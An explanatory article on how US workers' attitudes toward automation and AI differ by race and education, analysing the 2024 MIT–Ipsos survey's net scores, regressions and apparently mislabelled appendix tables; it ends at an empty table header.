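# How Workers' Attitudes to Automation Differ by Race and Education

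## What the surveys compare

Automation is technology that does tasks workers used to do, including industrial robots, office software and, in most recent surveys, artificial intelligence (AI). Pollsters and academics in the United States have asked workers about it for years. The answers differ by race and by whether workers have a college education, though not always in the direction economists would have guessed. The most detailed source is a January 2024 survey of about 9,000 workers in nine countries, more than half of them American, which the polling company Ipsos ran for researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Armstrong, Chen and colleagues (2024) reported in *Automation from the Worker's Perspective* that Black and Hispanic workers in the United States were far more optimistic than other workers about automation's effect on their jobs. The researchers had not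 expected this and had no clear explanation for it.

Results like this are easy to misread, mostly because pollsters ask several different questions that sound alike.

### Three questions about the same job

The MIT researchers asked workers three questions about most aspects of a job: whether automation and new technology affect that aspect for better or worse (perceived impact), how important it is to them (importance), and how often their employer invests in it (employer investment). All three measure opinions, so employer investment is how often workers think their employer makes an effort, not how much the employer spends.

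A worker's answers about impact, importance and employer investment can differ. Ann, an invented payroll clerk, is 61 and plans to retire at 65. Her office is getting new software. She thinks she will learn something from it, so she rates its impact on her skills and career as positive. She no longer cares much about her career, so she rates that aspect as unimportant. Her employer has never paid for a course, so she answers "never" on investment. By contrast, pay matters a great deal to her and her employer gives bonuses every quarter, but she expects the software to hold her pay down. Someone who saw only her answer about impact on skills might wrongly conclude that she is ambitious or that her employer trains people well.

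Four aspects of the job matter most for the comparisons by race and education:

- **Job security** is a worker's expectation of keeping the present job. Respondents saw only the words "your job security" and had to decide for themselves what would count as a threat.
- **Pay** was simply "your pay" in the questions on impact and importance. The investment question was narrower, and concerned "bonuses or financial incentives for good job performance that boost your pay". A well-paid worker who never gets a bonus could truthfully answer that the employer never invests in pay.
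- **Autonomy** is "the amount of control over what you do and when you do it".
- **Upward mobility** is "your ability to develop new skills and grow in your career". It joins learning to promotion, and a worker may expect one without the other.

Armstrong and colleagues published only figures on perceived impact for job security, so their tables cannot show whether the groups least worried about losing their jobs also care least about keeping them.

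Other pollsters categorize job concerns differently. In Ipsos' *Groundwork Collaborative Survey* (2026), a poll for an economic advocacy group, the question closest to job security was how likely a layoff was within three months. A single question covered "a raise, promotion, or bonus", which combines pay with advancement.

### One's own job and jobs in general

People are much more pessimistic about other people's jobs than about their own. In the June 2026 Ipsos poll of Americans aged 18 to 75 who had a job or wanted one, 6% of those in work expected AI to replace their job. When asked about their line of work, 28% of the whole sample saw a negative effect, and when asked about the US economy, 67% chose the statement that AI would make workers' experience worse by eliminating jobs and adding pressure. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) reported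 that 71% of adults in a Pew Research Center poll that same month expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the country over the next 20 years.

The 6% are people who expect AI to replace them, a smaller group than those who fear it will. Respondents had to pick one of five statements, and someone who thought replacement possible but unlikely would have picked a different one. Another 24% expected AI to make their job worse without replacing them. Even so, the gap between 6% and 67% is too large for wording alone to explain.

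This choice of question also affects whether a survey finds differences between groups. According to Ipsos' summary of the same poll, *American workers assess AI impact* (2026), the gloomy view of the economy was about equally common across races and education levels. But workers' views of their own jobs differed by education. Nearly half of those with a college degree thought AI would help them and improve their job, compared with one in five of those with a high school education or less.

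Another kind of question is about what automation *could* do. The American Staffing Association (ASA, 2023), a trade group, found that 57% of Black and 56% of Hispanic workers agreed that automation could easily replace their job, compared with 39% of white workers. Yet Black and Hispanic workers were also more likely to call automation a good thing for workers (67% and 60%, compared with 55%). Believing that automation could replace your job is evidently separate from disliking it.

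### The net score

For perceived impact, the MIT researchers used a five-point scale running from negative to positive, with 3 as neutral, and summed up the answers in a net score:

net score = percentage answering 4 or 5 − percentage answering 1 or 2

For job security, 30.5% of workers across the nine countries saw a positive impact and 27% a negative one, which gives a net score of 3.5. The remaining 42.5% were neutral and drop out of the subtraction. The executive summary by Armstrong and colleagues gives these totals:

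| Aspect of the job | Positive (%) | Neutral (%) | Negative (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job security | 30.5 | 42.5 | 27.0 | 3.5 |
| Pay | 28.8 | 46.4 | 24.8 | 3.9 |
| Autonomy | 37.9 | 42.2 | 19.9 | 18.0 |
| Upward mobility | 49.5 | 35.0 | 15.5 | 33.9 |

Two of the scores differ by a tenth from those calculated from the columns, presumably because of rounding. The totals pool individual workers, so the United States dominates them, with 4,833 respondents compared with about 500 in each other country. If each country counted equally, the average for job security would be about 11.

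A net score is convenient, but it doesn't show how many people are worried. Suppose that in one group 20% of workers are positive, 15% negative and 65% neutral, while in another 50% are positive and 45% negative. Both groups have a net score of 5, but the share of workers who are worried is three times as high in the second.

*U.S. Workers Are More Worried Than Hopeful About Future AI Use* (Lin and Parker, 2025) reports an October 2024 Pew survey in which workers could say that they felt worried, hopeful or both. Among workers with a bachelor's degree, 57% were worried and 44% hopeful, a gap of 13 points. Among those without one, 48% were worried and 30% hopeful, a gap of 18 points. Graduates look slightly less pessimistic by this measure, yet more of them are worried. The share of worried graduates is higher partly because Pew asked only workers who had heard of AI use in the workplace,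 and 91% of graduates had, compared with 76% of workers without a degree. Among those who had heard of it, about 63% were worried in both groups.

A gap between workers' views of automation's effect on their own jobs and on the wider economy seems likely in Armstrong and colleagues' survey as well, although they concluded that there was no clear one. About half of their respondents picked "decreased job security" as an effect on the wider economy, which the researchers considered consistent with the roughly neutral net score for workers' own jobs. But a net score near zero does not mean that half the workers expect harm. In the nine-country totals, 27% did, though the American share is probably somewhat higher.

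### Race and ethnicity

US pollsters generally sort people by how they describe themselves, using categories that follow a federal standard more or less closely. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets that standard and, in *The 2024 Statistical Policy Directive No. 15*, describes the categories as "socio-political constructs" with no biological meaning. The Congressional Research Service's *Revisions to Statistical Policy Directive No. 15* (2026) traces them from 1977, when there were four races and a separate distinction between Hispanic and non-Hispanic, through a 1997 revision that split Asians from Pacific Islanders and made self-identification the preferred method. In 2024 OMB merged the race and Hispanic questions into one, allowed several answers, and separated "Middle Eastern or North African" from "White". An OMB extension (2025) gives federal surveys until September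 2029 to adopt the change.

Polls of workers mostly report fewer groups than this. In weighting its 2026 poll, Ipsos put all Hispanic respondents in one category and divided the rest into white, Black, other and multiracial. A Black worker who also identifies as Hispanic therefore counts as Hispanic.

The "other" category is the most problematic. The published MIT–Ipsos tables divide workers into white, Black, Hispanic and "other", and the last group has 370 American workers, only 113 of them without college. Such a category can include Asian Americans, American Indians and Pacific Islanders, who have little in common in the labour market. The Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, described an older survey by the Joint Center for Political and Economic Studies in which white, Black and Hispanic respondents were about equally likely to view automation negatively, while Asian Americans were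 significantly more positive. A single "other" row would partly hide that difference by averaging Asian Americans with other groups.

All of the racial comparisons are of American workers. The MIT researchers broke down their results by race only for the United States, and doing so for other countries would probably have been impractical. A category such as Hispanic would mean little in Poland or Japan, and with 500 workers per country, most groups would have very few people.

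### The college line

The surveys also define "college" differently. Lin and Parker, writing for Pew, count only people with at least a bachelor's degree as graduates. Their "some college" group includes people with an associate degree, usually a two-year qualification, and people who left college without a degree.

The MIT researchers recorded four levels of education, from less than high school to a bachelor's degree or higher, but used only two in their tables of race and education. They note that the link between education and attitudes is weak or not statistically significant with two levels, but negative and significant with four. They limited the education analysis to the United States because each country measured education differently. The Ipsos survey compares degree holders with people who have a high school education or less. This leaves out everyone in between and will usually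 produce a larger gap than comparing degree holders with all workers who lack a degree.

### Weights and margins of error

No poll gets a perfect cross-section of workers, so pollsters correct for the imbalance with weights. If a group makes up 12% of the workforce but only 6% of the respondents, each answer from that group counts double. Ipsos weighted its 2026 sample to match government figures on gender, age, race, region, education, income and other characteristics. The method, known as raking, adjusts the sample to one characteristic at a time. Correcting for education disturbs the balance by race, so the process repeats until the sample matches the figures on every characteristic at once.

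Race and education were separate entries on that list. The weights therefore make the share of respondents who are Black and the share without a degree match the population, but they don't ensure that the share who are both Black and without a degree matches too. Weights also can't help if the people in a group who answer polls think differently from those who don't.

The margin of error describes the luck of the draw. Ipsos gives 2.7 percentage points at the 95% confidence level for its 1,533 respondents. Roughly, if Ipsos repeated the poll many times with new random samples, about 95 results in 100 would fall within 2.7 points of what a poll of the whole labour force would show. The usual formula is

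margin = 1.96 × √(d × p(1 − p) / n)

where *n* is the number of respondents, *p* is the share giving an answer (pollsters use 0.5, the worst case) and *d* is the design effect, a penalty for weighting. With Ipsos's design effect of 1.16 the formula gives 2.7 points, the same precision as about 1,320 respondents who needed no weights.

The margin of error is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so a group a quarter of the size has twice the margin. The Heldrich Center's *Work Trends* (2024), a Rutgers University survey, had a margin of 4.3 points for 737 people in the labour force, and the researchers warned of higher margins for demographic subgroups. A difference between two groups is even less certain because it carries the sampling error of both. The margin covers only sampling error, so a confusing question can distort the results more than a small sample does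 without changing the margin.

### What economists would predict

Economists have two main accounts of whom new technology hurts. Under *skill-biased technological change*, technology raises the productivity of educated workers more than that of others, so employers want more graduates and pay them better, and workers with less education fall behind. Under *routine-biased technological change*, the effect depends on the task, because machines can substitute for people who do repetitive work by fixed rules but help people whose work is varied and calls for thought.

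Both accounts suggest that less educated workers have more to fear. This is nearly true by definition for skill bias, but for routine bias it depends on who does the routine work, some of which is done in offices by people like Ann. Armstrong and colleagues hypothesised from this literature that more educated workers would view automation more favourably, and that workers with fewer routine tasks and more problem-solving would too. Neither theory includes a prediction about race itself, so one could only derive it from each group's education and jobs.

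Either theory can predict attitudes only if workers judge their own risk more or less correctly. Some older polls fit that assumption. The Aspen Institute cites figures in which 53% of people with a high school education or less thought automation had mostly harmed workers, compared with 42% of those with a bachelor's degree. *Automation, Skills and the Future of Work* (Mulas-Granados, Varghese and colleagues, 2019) used a survey of 11,000 workers in several countries and found negative views more common among poorer workers and those with less stable jobs.

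Lin and Parker found that, among American workers who used AI little or not at all in their jobs in 2024, 44% of those with a bachelor's degree thought AI could do at least some of their work, compared with 22% of those without one. If these workers are right, graduates may have at least as much reason to worry about AI as workers without a degree.

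## The 2024 MIT–Ipsos survey: what workers expect automation to do

Ipsos ran the MIT survey in Australia, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Poland, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. Armstrong and colleagues give the total as more than 9,000 workers, although the rows of their country table add up to 8,868. Respondents answered more than 200 questions. The early questions covered their job, their employer, the technology they used at work, and how trusting and satisfied they were. Later, respondents rated how automation and new technology would affect their own job security, pay, autonomy, upward mobility, and safety and comfort. The questionnaire ended with an experiment on bonuses and worker input, and pictures of robots.

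In the survey, "automation and new technology" covered everything from factory robots to generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text or images on request). A warehouse worker may have been thinking of robots and an accountant of ChatGPT, so some of the difference between education groups could come from people picturing different technologies.

Amazon sponsored the survey, but the researchers state that they designed it and did the research independently. They also acknowledge funding from the Siegel Family Endowment, a foundation, and support from a joint MIT–Amazon research hub. When Amazon announced the partnership, it had more than 750,000 mobile robots in its warehouses and hoped to learn how to build robots that improve its employees' experience. Amazon called the study "fully independent" and led with the finding that 60% of employees who had interacted with robots and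 AI expected positive effects on their safety, career development and productivity. Amazon had an obvious interest in favorable results, but the answer scale was symmetrical, and some of the American results were unfavorable. Americans had net scores of 35 for upward mobility, 30 for safety and comfort and 14 for autonomy, but −1 for pay and −5 for job security. No other country had a negative score on any measure.

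### Net scores by race and education

These are the net scores of the American workers:

| Race | Education | Job security | Upward mobility | Pay | Autonomy | Safety and comfort | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | No college | 14 | 33 | 9 | 17 | 35 | 263 |
| Black | College | 3 | 46 | 9 | 20 | 46 | 184 |
| Hispanic | No college | 15 | 32 | 16 | 26 | 31 | 373 |
| Hispanic | College | 1 | 39 | 5 | 21 | 31 | 201 |
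| White | No college | −8 | 24 | −6 | 6 | 27 | 1,531 |
| White | College | −9 | 43 | −3 | 16 | 30 | 1,935 |
| Other | No college | −5 | 19 | 3 | 5 | 27 | 113 |
| Other | College | −9 | 44 | −1 | 15 | 35 | 257 |

Armstrong and colleagues describe the "no college" group as workers without a college degree, so it probably includes people who started college and didn't finish. It is less clear whether it includes people with a two-year associate degree.

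The education result comes from **job security**, and mostly from Black and Hispanic workers. Black workers without college had a net score of 14, compared with 3 for those with college, and the corresponding scores for Hispanic workers were 15 and 1. Education made almost no difference among white workers, who make up 71% of the workers in the table and scored −8 without college and −9 with it. The racial differences are larger. Black and Hispanic workers without college scored more than 20 points above white workers without college, and those with college scored 10 to 12 points above white workers with college.

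For **upward mobility**, the education gap was reversed, with workers with college more positive in every racial group. Every group expected automation to help on balance. White workers scored 24 without college and 43 with it, Black workers 33 and 46, and Hispanic workers 32 and 39. White workers' views on job security hardly varied with education, but they differed by 19 points on whether technology would help them learn and advance. Race mattered less here, particularly among workers with college, whose scores all fell between 39 and 46.

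Views on pay varied much more by race than by education. Black workers scored 9 with or without college. Hispanic workers were positive in both groups, scoring 16 without college and 5 with it. White workers were slightly negative in both, scoring −6 without college and −3 with it.

Results on **autonomy** were mixed. White workers with college scored 10 points higher than those without (16 and 6). Black workers differed by only 3 points in the same direction, and Hispanic workers by 5 points in the opposite one. In groups of 200 to 400 people, differences this small could easily be chance. A more solid result is that Black and Hispanic workers without college, at 17 and 26, scored well above white workers without college, who were the most doubtful that technology would give them more control over their work.

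### How much of the education gap is due to race

Black and Hispanic workers were more optimistic about job security, and more of them were in the non-college group, so some of the difference between the education groups must be due to race. The table allows a rough estimate of how much.

Weighting each net score by the number of workers in its row gives the average for each education group:

no college: (263 × 14 + 373 × 15 + 113 × (−5) + 1,531 × (−8)) / 2,280 = −1.6

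college: (184 × 3 + 201 × 1 + 257 × (−9) + 1,935 × (−9)) / 2,577 = −7.4

The raw gap is therefore 5.8 points. But Black and Hispanic workers make up 28% of the non-college group and only 15% of the college group. To take this out of the comparison, suppose that both groups had the racial mix of the whole table, which is 9.2% Black, 11.8% Hispanic, 7.6% other and 71.4% white:

no college: 0.092 × 14 + 0.118 × 15 + 0.076 × (−5) + 0.714 × (−8) = −3.0

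college: 0.092 × 3 + 0.118 × 1 + 0.076 × (−9) + 0.714 × (−9) = −6.7

Adjusting for racial mix reduces the gap to 3.7 points, so differences in racial mix account for a little over a third of the raw gap. Black and Hispanic workers make up 21% of the workers in the table but contribute about 2.7 of the remaining 3.7 points. If education had made as little difference among them as it did among white workers, the adjusted gap would be about 1 point.

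The reverse adjustment, which gives every racial group the same mix of education, changes the results much less. Black workers then score 17 points above white workers instead of 18, and Hispanic workers score 16 points above white workers instead of 19, so education explains little of the racial gap.

These figures are approximate because the published scores are rounded to whole points and the worker counts come from the sample, which may differ somewhat from the American workforce. But averaging all eight rows this way reproduces the national scores for all five aspects, so the method can't be far off.

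The press mostly used a different figure. MIT News quotes a report's finding that 27.4% of workers without a college degree expected automation to benefit their job security, compared with 23.7% of those with one. This difference is also 3.7 points, but only by coincidence. It compares only the positive answers and does not adjust for race. If the percentages refer to the same American workers as the table, the net scores imply that about 29% of workers without a degree and 31% of those with one expected harm. Pessimists outnumbered optimists in both groups, and the most common answer in both was neutral.

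The headline of the quoted report, Bloomberg Law's *Blue-Collar Workers More Open to AI in Workplace, MIT Study Says* (2024), exaggerates a small difference on one aspect of the job. Workers without college were less positive than graduates about upward mobility and, on average, about autonomy. The abstract on MIT's web page for the paper by Armstrong and colleagues similarly links more education with negative attitudes without qualification, whereas the abstract in the paper itself adds "in some cases".

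### What the regressions show about education

Armstrong and colleagues base their conclusion about education mainly on regressions, which estimate how much attitudes differ with education among workers who are alike in other respects. One set of regressions used a composite score, the average of a worker's answers on all five aspects. The other used only job security and estimated how likely a worker was to see a positive impact. Both used the four-level measure of education, and each coefficient gives the change for one step up in education.

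| Characteristics held constant | Composite score | Job security (log-odds) | Job security (odds multiplied by) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, full-time work, trust, income, type of job and tasks | −0.01 (not significant) | −0.19 | 0.83 |
| The same, plus job satisfaction, feeling valued, technology use and six other characteristics | −0.05 | −0.29 | 0.75 |
| The same, plus what workers value and what employers invest in | −0.04 | −0.29 | 0.75 |

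Education made no measurable difference to the composite score until the researchers added job satisfaction, feeling valued by the employer, technology use and several related variables. Its coefficient was then negative and statistically significant, but small. In that model, a worker with a bachelor's degree would score 0.15 points lower on the five-point scale than one with less than a high school education.

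The composite also hides the pattern in the table because it averages aspects on which the education gap runs in opposite directions. Without controls, the college group is more positive, with an average net score across the five aspects of about 17, compared with 13 for the non-college group.

### Why the added controls matter

Controlling for characteristics that come before education and also affect attitudes makes a comparison fairer, but controlling for job satisfaction and feeling valued may not, because education may affect both.

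Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose that 70 of 100 graduates feel valued at work, but only 40 of 100 non-graduates do, and that people who feel valued are more positive about automation:

| | Feel valued | Don't feel valued | Average of all 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 3.2 | 2.9 | 3.11 |
| Non-graduates | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.12 |

Overall, graduates and non-graduates are almost equally positive, but graduates are 0.1 lower both among people who feel valued and among people who don't. A regression would give −0.1 if it controlled for feeling valued and −0.01 if it didn't. Both figures are correct. The first compares graduates with non-graduates who feel equally valued, while the second compares the two groups as they are, including any advantage a degree gives graduates in finding an employer who values them.

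Statisticians call a variable like this a mediator, because part of the effect passes through it. Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2019) explain in *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Control* that controlling for a mediator blocks part of the effect one is trying to estimate. In the MIT survey, the overall link of −0.01 between education and the composite score is roughly the sum of −0.05 that remains after adding the controls and +0.04 that passes through them. More educated workers apparently had more of the characteristics associated with optimism, which roughly offset their greater wariness.

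One of the added variables is especially awkward as a control because it is hardly separate from optimism about technology. "Champions", people who call themselves strong advocates of technology in their workplace, scored 0.23 points higher on the composite, the largest coefficient in that model. A majority of white, Black and Hispanic workers with college were champions, compared with 39% of white and 33% of Black workers without it. Armstrong and colleagues included the variable partly to check that champions and optimists were largely the same people. Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for consequences of the outcome, and advocacy is plausibly a consequence of optimism. Holding advocacy constant comes close to estimating education's effect on optimism among people who are equally optimistic.

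Even the regressions with the fewest controls include income and job tasks, which depend partly on education. Workers who spent most of their time solving complex problems scored 0.21 points higher on the composite. Such work was more common among workers with college (34% to 38%, depending on race) than among those without (23% to 32%). These percentages may not be exact, because they come from an appendix table whose figures for some other characteristics differ from those in the paper's main tables.

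The regressions with more controls are still useful. An employer may well want to know whether, of two equally satisfied employees who use the same technology, the more educated one is likely to be more worried. But these regressions don't show that graduates in general view automation more negatively than other workers do.

### Job security and the odds

The evidence on job security is stronger, because the coefficient was already negative and significant before the researchers added satisfaction and the other variables. These coefficients are in log-odds. Raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of a coefficient gives the number by which to multiply the odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't.

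With the coefficient of −0.19, each step up in education multiplies the odds of expecting a benefit by 0.83, a reduction of 17%. Among workers without college, 27.4% expect a benefit, so their odds are 0.274 / 0.726 = 0.377. For a group with those odds, one step up in education lowers them to 0.377 × 0.83 = 0.313, and the share expecting a benefit falls from 27.4% to 23.8%. With the coefficient of −0.29, the odds fall by 25% per step and the share falls to about 22%. Three steps, from less than high school to a bachelor's degree, would cut the odds by 43% or 58%, depending on the controls.

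These figures depend on treating education as a scale with four roughly equal steps. When education is split only into college and non-college, the link is weak or not statistically significant. The four-step result could still be right, because workers who never finished high school may be more optimistic than those with some college, and a two-way split puts both in the same group. But in that case the difference isn't mainly between graduates and everyone else, though most readers will take it that way. The paper's summary is confusing because it lists the hypothesis that more educated workers are more favourable as "rejected" and the measure as college versus non-college, while the printed regressions use the four-level variable. The college versus non-college results support neither the hypothesis nor its opposite.

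### Race in the regressions

Armstrong and colleagues write that their models included race. The printed tables have no coefficients for it, and the numbers underneath them show that those particular models left it out. The simplest composite model has 4,951 observations and 4,941 degrees of freedom left over, so it estimated ten quantities. Nine are the coefficients in the table and the tenth is the constant. (The number of observations is itself a puzzle, since the country table has only 4,833 American workers.)

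The racial result therefore rests on the table of net scores, or on models that the researchers didn't publish. Leaving race out of the model also affects the education coefficient, which then partly reflects the optimism of Black and Hispanic workers, who are more common in the less educated groups. The calculation above suggests that this effect accounts for a sizeable part of the gap in job security. Adding race would probably bring the −0.19 closer to zero, though nobody can say by how much without the individual answers. A single education coefficient would still assume that education matters equally for everyone. The model would need a separate one for each racial group to allow for the differences in the table.

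The regressions also leave most of the differences between workers unexplained. The simplest composite model accounts for 4% of the variation in scores and the fullest US model for 16%, so knowing someone's education, income, age and tasks would hardly help in guessing their attitude.

Problem-solving stands out among the characteristics. In the simplest job-security model, workers who did a lot of it had 1.9 times the odds of expecting automation to benefit their job security, while routine work made no measurable difference. People who did a lot of both were the most optimistic. Across the countries surveyed, their net scores for job security were 25 in office jobs and 21.5 in physical jobs, compared with −5 and −6 for people who did a lot of routine work and little problem-solving. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that people with problems to solve may be glad to hand over the routine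 part of their work. This pattern is hard to reconcile with a simple version of routine-biased change.

### Possible reasons for the education result

In their conclusion, Armstrong and colleagues discuss three reasons why less educated workers might be more optimistic about job security: ignorance of the technology, comfort in their jobs and experience on the shop floor. These should affect white workers too, so they don't easily explain why white workers without college were hardly more optimistic than those with it.

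**They may not see the threat.** The researchers think this unlikely, because workers with more exposure to new technology were more optimistic about job security. If optimism came from ignorance, experience should reduce it. But they note elsewhere that optimists may end up in jobs with more technology, in which case the link is little evidence of how experience affects optimism.

Later evidence on generative AI goes against them. Hartley, Jolevski and colleagues (2026), in *The Labor Market Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence and Job Loss Fears*, surveyed about 25,100 American workers between December 2024 and March 2026. In the first round, nearly half of workers with graduate degrees used generative AI at work, compared with 37% with only a bachelor's degree and about 20% with a high school education or some college. People who used it at work put their chance of losing their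 job to it within two years at 25% on average, compared with 18% for those who didn't. Among users, those who used it ten more hours a week put their chance 3.2 percentage points higher, even when comparing people in the same broad occupation and demographic group. Some of them may use AI more because they are worried. Still, the pattern is consistent with less educated workers worrying less partly because they have seen less of what AI can do.

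The people who worry less may so far have judged the risk better, since Hartley and colleagues found no statistically significant effect of generative AI on job openings or layoffs in the more exposed occupations. Less educated workers aren't generally complacent, either. In October 2023, Ipsos published a preview poll from the same MIT and Amazon project, with a separate sample of 1,024 adults. According to *Americans are hopeful automation and robotics technology will have a positive impact* (2023), two in five people with a high school diploma or less expected difficulty adapting to automation at work, compared with about one in five of those who had attended college. People who expect difficulty adapting don't necessarily expect to lose their jobs, but they do expect automation to change something about their work.

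It is also unclear whether the education gap appears in other surveys. The Boston Fed's *Shaping the Future of Work* reports that in December 2024 about 10% to 13% of workers at most education levels worried that AI would harm them at work. The exception was workers with doctorates, none of whom did.

Workers may be comfortable in their own jobs while disliking automation in general. Armstrong and colleagues compare this to voters who approve of their own member of Congress but not of Congress. The preview poll found a mild contrast of this kind, as 48% of Americans expected to adapt easily themselves and 41% expected their co-workers to. The contrast could explain the education result only if it were stronger among less educated workers. In the 2026 poll for the Groundwork Collaborative, it was stronger among graduates, who were as gloomy as everyone else about AI in general but much more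 hopeful about their own jobs.

The regressions give little support to this idea either. If less educated workers were more optimistic because they were happier in their jobs, controlling for job satisfaction should have shrunk the education coefficient. Instead it grew, from −0.19 to −0.29. The researchers added eight other variables at the same time, so this is only a rough test.

**Workers may have seen how hard it is to replace people.** Those who have watched a robot break down repeatedly may not expect it to take their job, and others may have noticed that companies buying new machines tend to be growing and hiring. Armstrong and colleagues favour this explanation because it fits what they have seen in factories and offices, where automation is messy and companies struggle to cut staff even when they try.

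Later fieldwork by Armstrong and Shah supports the claim that replacing people is difficult. *Humans in the Loop* (2026) studied more than twenty companies experimenting with generative AI. Three years after ChatGPT came out, organisations were still struggling to get beyond pilot projects, and the workers involved were increasingly supervising a process instead of carrying it out. But much of this evidence concerned professional and technical staff at large employers, and it leaves open whether workers without a degree understand the difficulty better than graduates do.

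Working alongside robots may make people more optimistic about their job security. In the survey, people in operations, production and warehousing, who are the most likely to have worked with robots, had about 19% higher odds than other workers of expecting automation to benefit their job security, with education and tasks held constant. However, controlling for how often workers used automation software, robots and AI did not reduce the education gap, so differences in the amount of experience don't explain it. Experience could explain the gap only if workers without a degree drew different lessons from the same amount of it, and the survey had no question that could show this.

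Armstrong and colleagues did not explain the optimism of Black and Hispanic workers, leaving that to future research. The reasons they gave for the education result would not fully account for it, since college-educated Black and Hispanic workers were also more optimistic about job security than white workers with the same education.

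## The same survey on what workers value and what employers invest in

In the MIT survey, workers also rated how important each aspect of a job was to their enjoyment of work, and how often their employer invested in it. Armstrong and colleagues counted an aspect as important if a worker called it "very" or "extremely" important. They counted an employer as investing if the worker answered "frequently" or "all the time". These are the American totals, next to the net scores for automation:

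| Aspect of the job | Important (%) | Employer invests (%) | Gap (points) | Net score for automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 70 | 20 | 50 | −1 |
| Safety and comfort | 60 | 34 | 26 | 30 |
| Autonomy | 57 | 45 | 12 | 14 |
| Upward mobility | 40 | 29 | 11 | 35 |

Americans expected automation to do the most for upward mobility, which they valued least, and the least for pay, which they valued most. Workers in all nine countries valued pay most. In the United States, upward mobility ranked 17 points below the next aspect. The gap was never more than 10 points in the other countries, and in Italy and Poland autonomy came last. The researchers advise comparing answers within countries rather than between them, because people in different countries use answer scales differently, but this should have little effect on the rankings within each country.

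Armstrong and colleagues see "untapped potential" for employers to use new technology to help workers learn and advance. They note that more workers said their employer never or rarely invested in upward mobility than said it did so often. But 60% of Americans did not call upward mobility very important, so an employer who wanted to win over most of the workforce might do better to start with pay.

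### How to read the gaps

The 50-point gap for pay is partly due to the survey's wording, because the question about employers' investment covered only bonuses and incentives. The gap doesn't show that half of American workers feel underpaid.

For **safety and comfort**, the two questions match more closely. But 80% of the American workers had what the researchers classify as office jobs, and those whose desk and chair are already fine may see little for their employer to invest in. The 26-point gap probably includes some of these workers.

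The investment question on autonomy was about "additional control", while the importance question was about control in general. Workers who have always set their own hours may value that control highly without ever getting more of it. Even so, American employers did best on autonomy, with 45% of workers reporting frequent investment.

**Upward mobility** has the smallest gap between what workers value and what employers invest in. It is also the cleanest comparison, because both questions used the same words about developing skills and growing in a career. Employers invested in upward mobility less often than in autonomy or in safety and comfort, so the gap is small because fewer workers cared about it.

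None of these gaps is the share of workers who want something and don't get it. If *I* is the percentage who find an aspect important and *E* the percentage whose employer invests in it, the share who find it important but see no frequent investment lies between two limits:

lowest: *I* − *E* (or zero, if *E* is larger)

highest: the smaller of *I* and 100 − *E*

For autonomy, this gives a range of 12% to 55%. The share would be 12% if employers gave extra control only to people who valued it, 55% if they gave it first to people who didn't, and about 31% (57% × 0.55) if the two answers were unrelated. The range is 11% to 40% for upward mobility and 50% to 70% for pay. Narrowing these ranges would require the individual answers.

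### The column headings in the appendix

Armstrong and colleagues break these answers down by race and education in two appendix tables. One covers workers' characteristics, such as job satisfaction and early adoption of technology, and the other covers what workers value and what employers invest in. Judging from the arithmetic, most of the column headings appear to be wrong, though the researchers have not said so.

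The problem is easiest to see in the column headed as the importance of pay. Weighting each group's figure by its number of workers gives:

(263 × 52 + 373 × 41 + 113 × 34 + 1,531 × 33 + 184 × 52 + 201 × 55 + 257 × 42 + 1,935 × 41) / 4,857 = 40.0

The national figure is 70%. The same averaging method reproduced the national net scores for all five aspects of the job, so the method itself works.

Survey weights can't explain the difference either, because the eight figures in the column run from 33% to 55% and any weighted average of them must fall within that range. The column on early adopters has the opposite problem. Its figures run from 67% to 76%, but only 30% of American workers overall were early adopters, and the share across the nine countries was around a third, according to the paper's text.

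The averages make sense if each column of numbers belongs under the heading two places to its right:

| Printed heading | Average of the eight groups (%) | National figure for that heading (%) | Heading two places to the right | National figure for that heading (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine tasks | 64 | 49 | Job satisfaction | 64 |
| Problem-solving | 30 | 27 | Early adopter | 30 |
| Job satisfaction | 61 | 64 | Important: safety and comfort | 60 |
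| Early adopter | 70 | 30 | Important: pay | 70 |
| Important: safety and comfort | 56 | 60 | Important: autonomy | 57 |
| Important: pay | 40 | 70 | Important: upward mobility | 40 |
| Important: autonomy | 34 | 57 | Invests: safety and comfort | 34 |
| Important: upward mobility | 20 | 40 | Invests: pay | 20 |
| Invests: safety and comfort | 45 | 34 | Invests: autonomy | 45 |
| Invests: pay | 29 | 20 | Invests: upward mobility | 29 |

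Under the printed headings, the averages differ from the national figures by a mean of about 16 points. After the shift, the mean difference is about a quarter of a point and the largest is 0.6. Ten matches this close are very unlikely to be a coincidence.

Two columns are left over at the end. The last, labeled as investment in upward mobility, averages 27.0% for workers without college and 23.6% for those with it. These averages are close to the 27.4% and 23.7% that MIT News quoted for workers who expect automation to benefit their job security. Rounding in the group figures could explain the difference. The other leftover column averages 42% and matches no published national figure.

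A stricter cut-off for "important" in the appendix can't explain all the differences, because it would lower the figures in every column, and the printed figures for early adopters and for investment in pay and safety are higher than the national ones. It could explain the lower share for pay, which might well have dropped from 70% to 40% if the researchers had counted only "extremely important" there.

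The shift doesn't explain every column. The first column of percentages, headed "office jobs", averages 44%, but the national figure is 80%. Moving it two places would make it the column for routine work, where the national figure is 49%. The second column, on feeling valued by the employer, has no national figure to check it against. One possible cause is that the columns for routine tasks and problem-solving dropped out of the table, and all the later numbers moved two places left while the headings stayed in place. That would mean the second column is correctly labelled, but it wouldn't explain the first.

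If this is an error, it also affects the complex problem-solving figures in the discussion of the regressions above (34% to 38% with college and 23% to 32% without), which come from the column that seems to hold early adopters. The regressions themselves should be unaffected, because the researchers would have run them on the individual answers, not on these tables.

The web page for Armstrong and colleagues' paper also lists the Ipsos crosstabs, which are tables of answers broken down by group. These could settle the question if they combine race with education. As of June 2026, the MIT Industrial Performance Center, which Armstrong and Shah direct, listed only the September 2024 paper and its executive summary among its publications, with no corrected version.

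### The two readings

Each cell below gives two percentages, first the one under the printed heading and then the one after the shift.

| Group | Important: safety and comfort | Important: pay | Important: autonomy | Important: upward mobility | Invests: safety and comfort | Invests: pay | Invests: autonomy | Invests: upward mobility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
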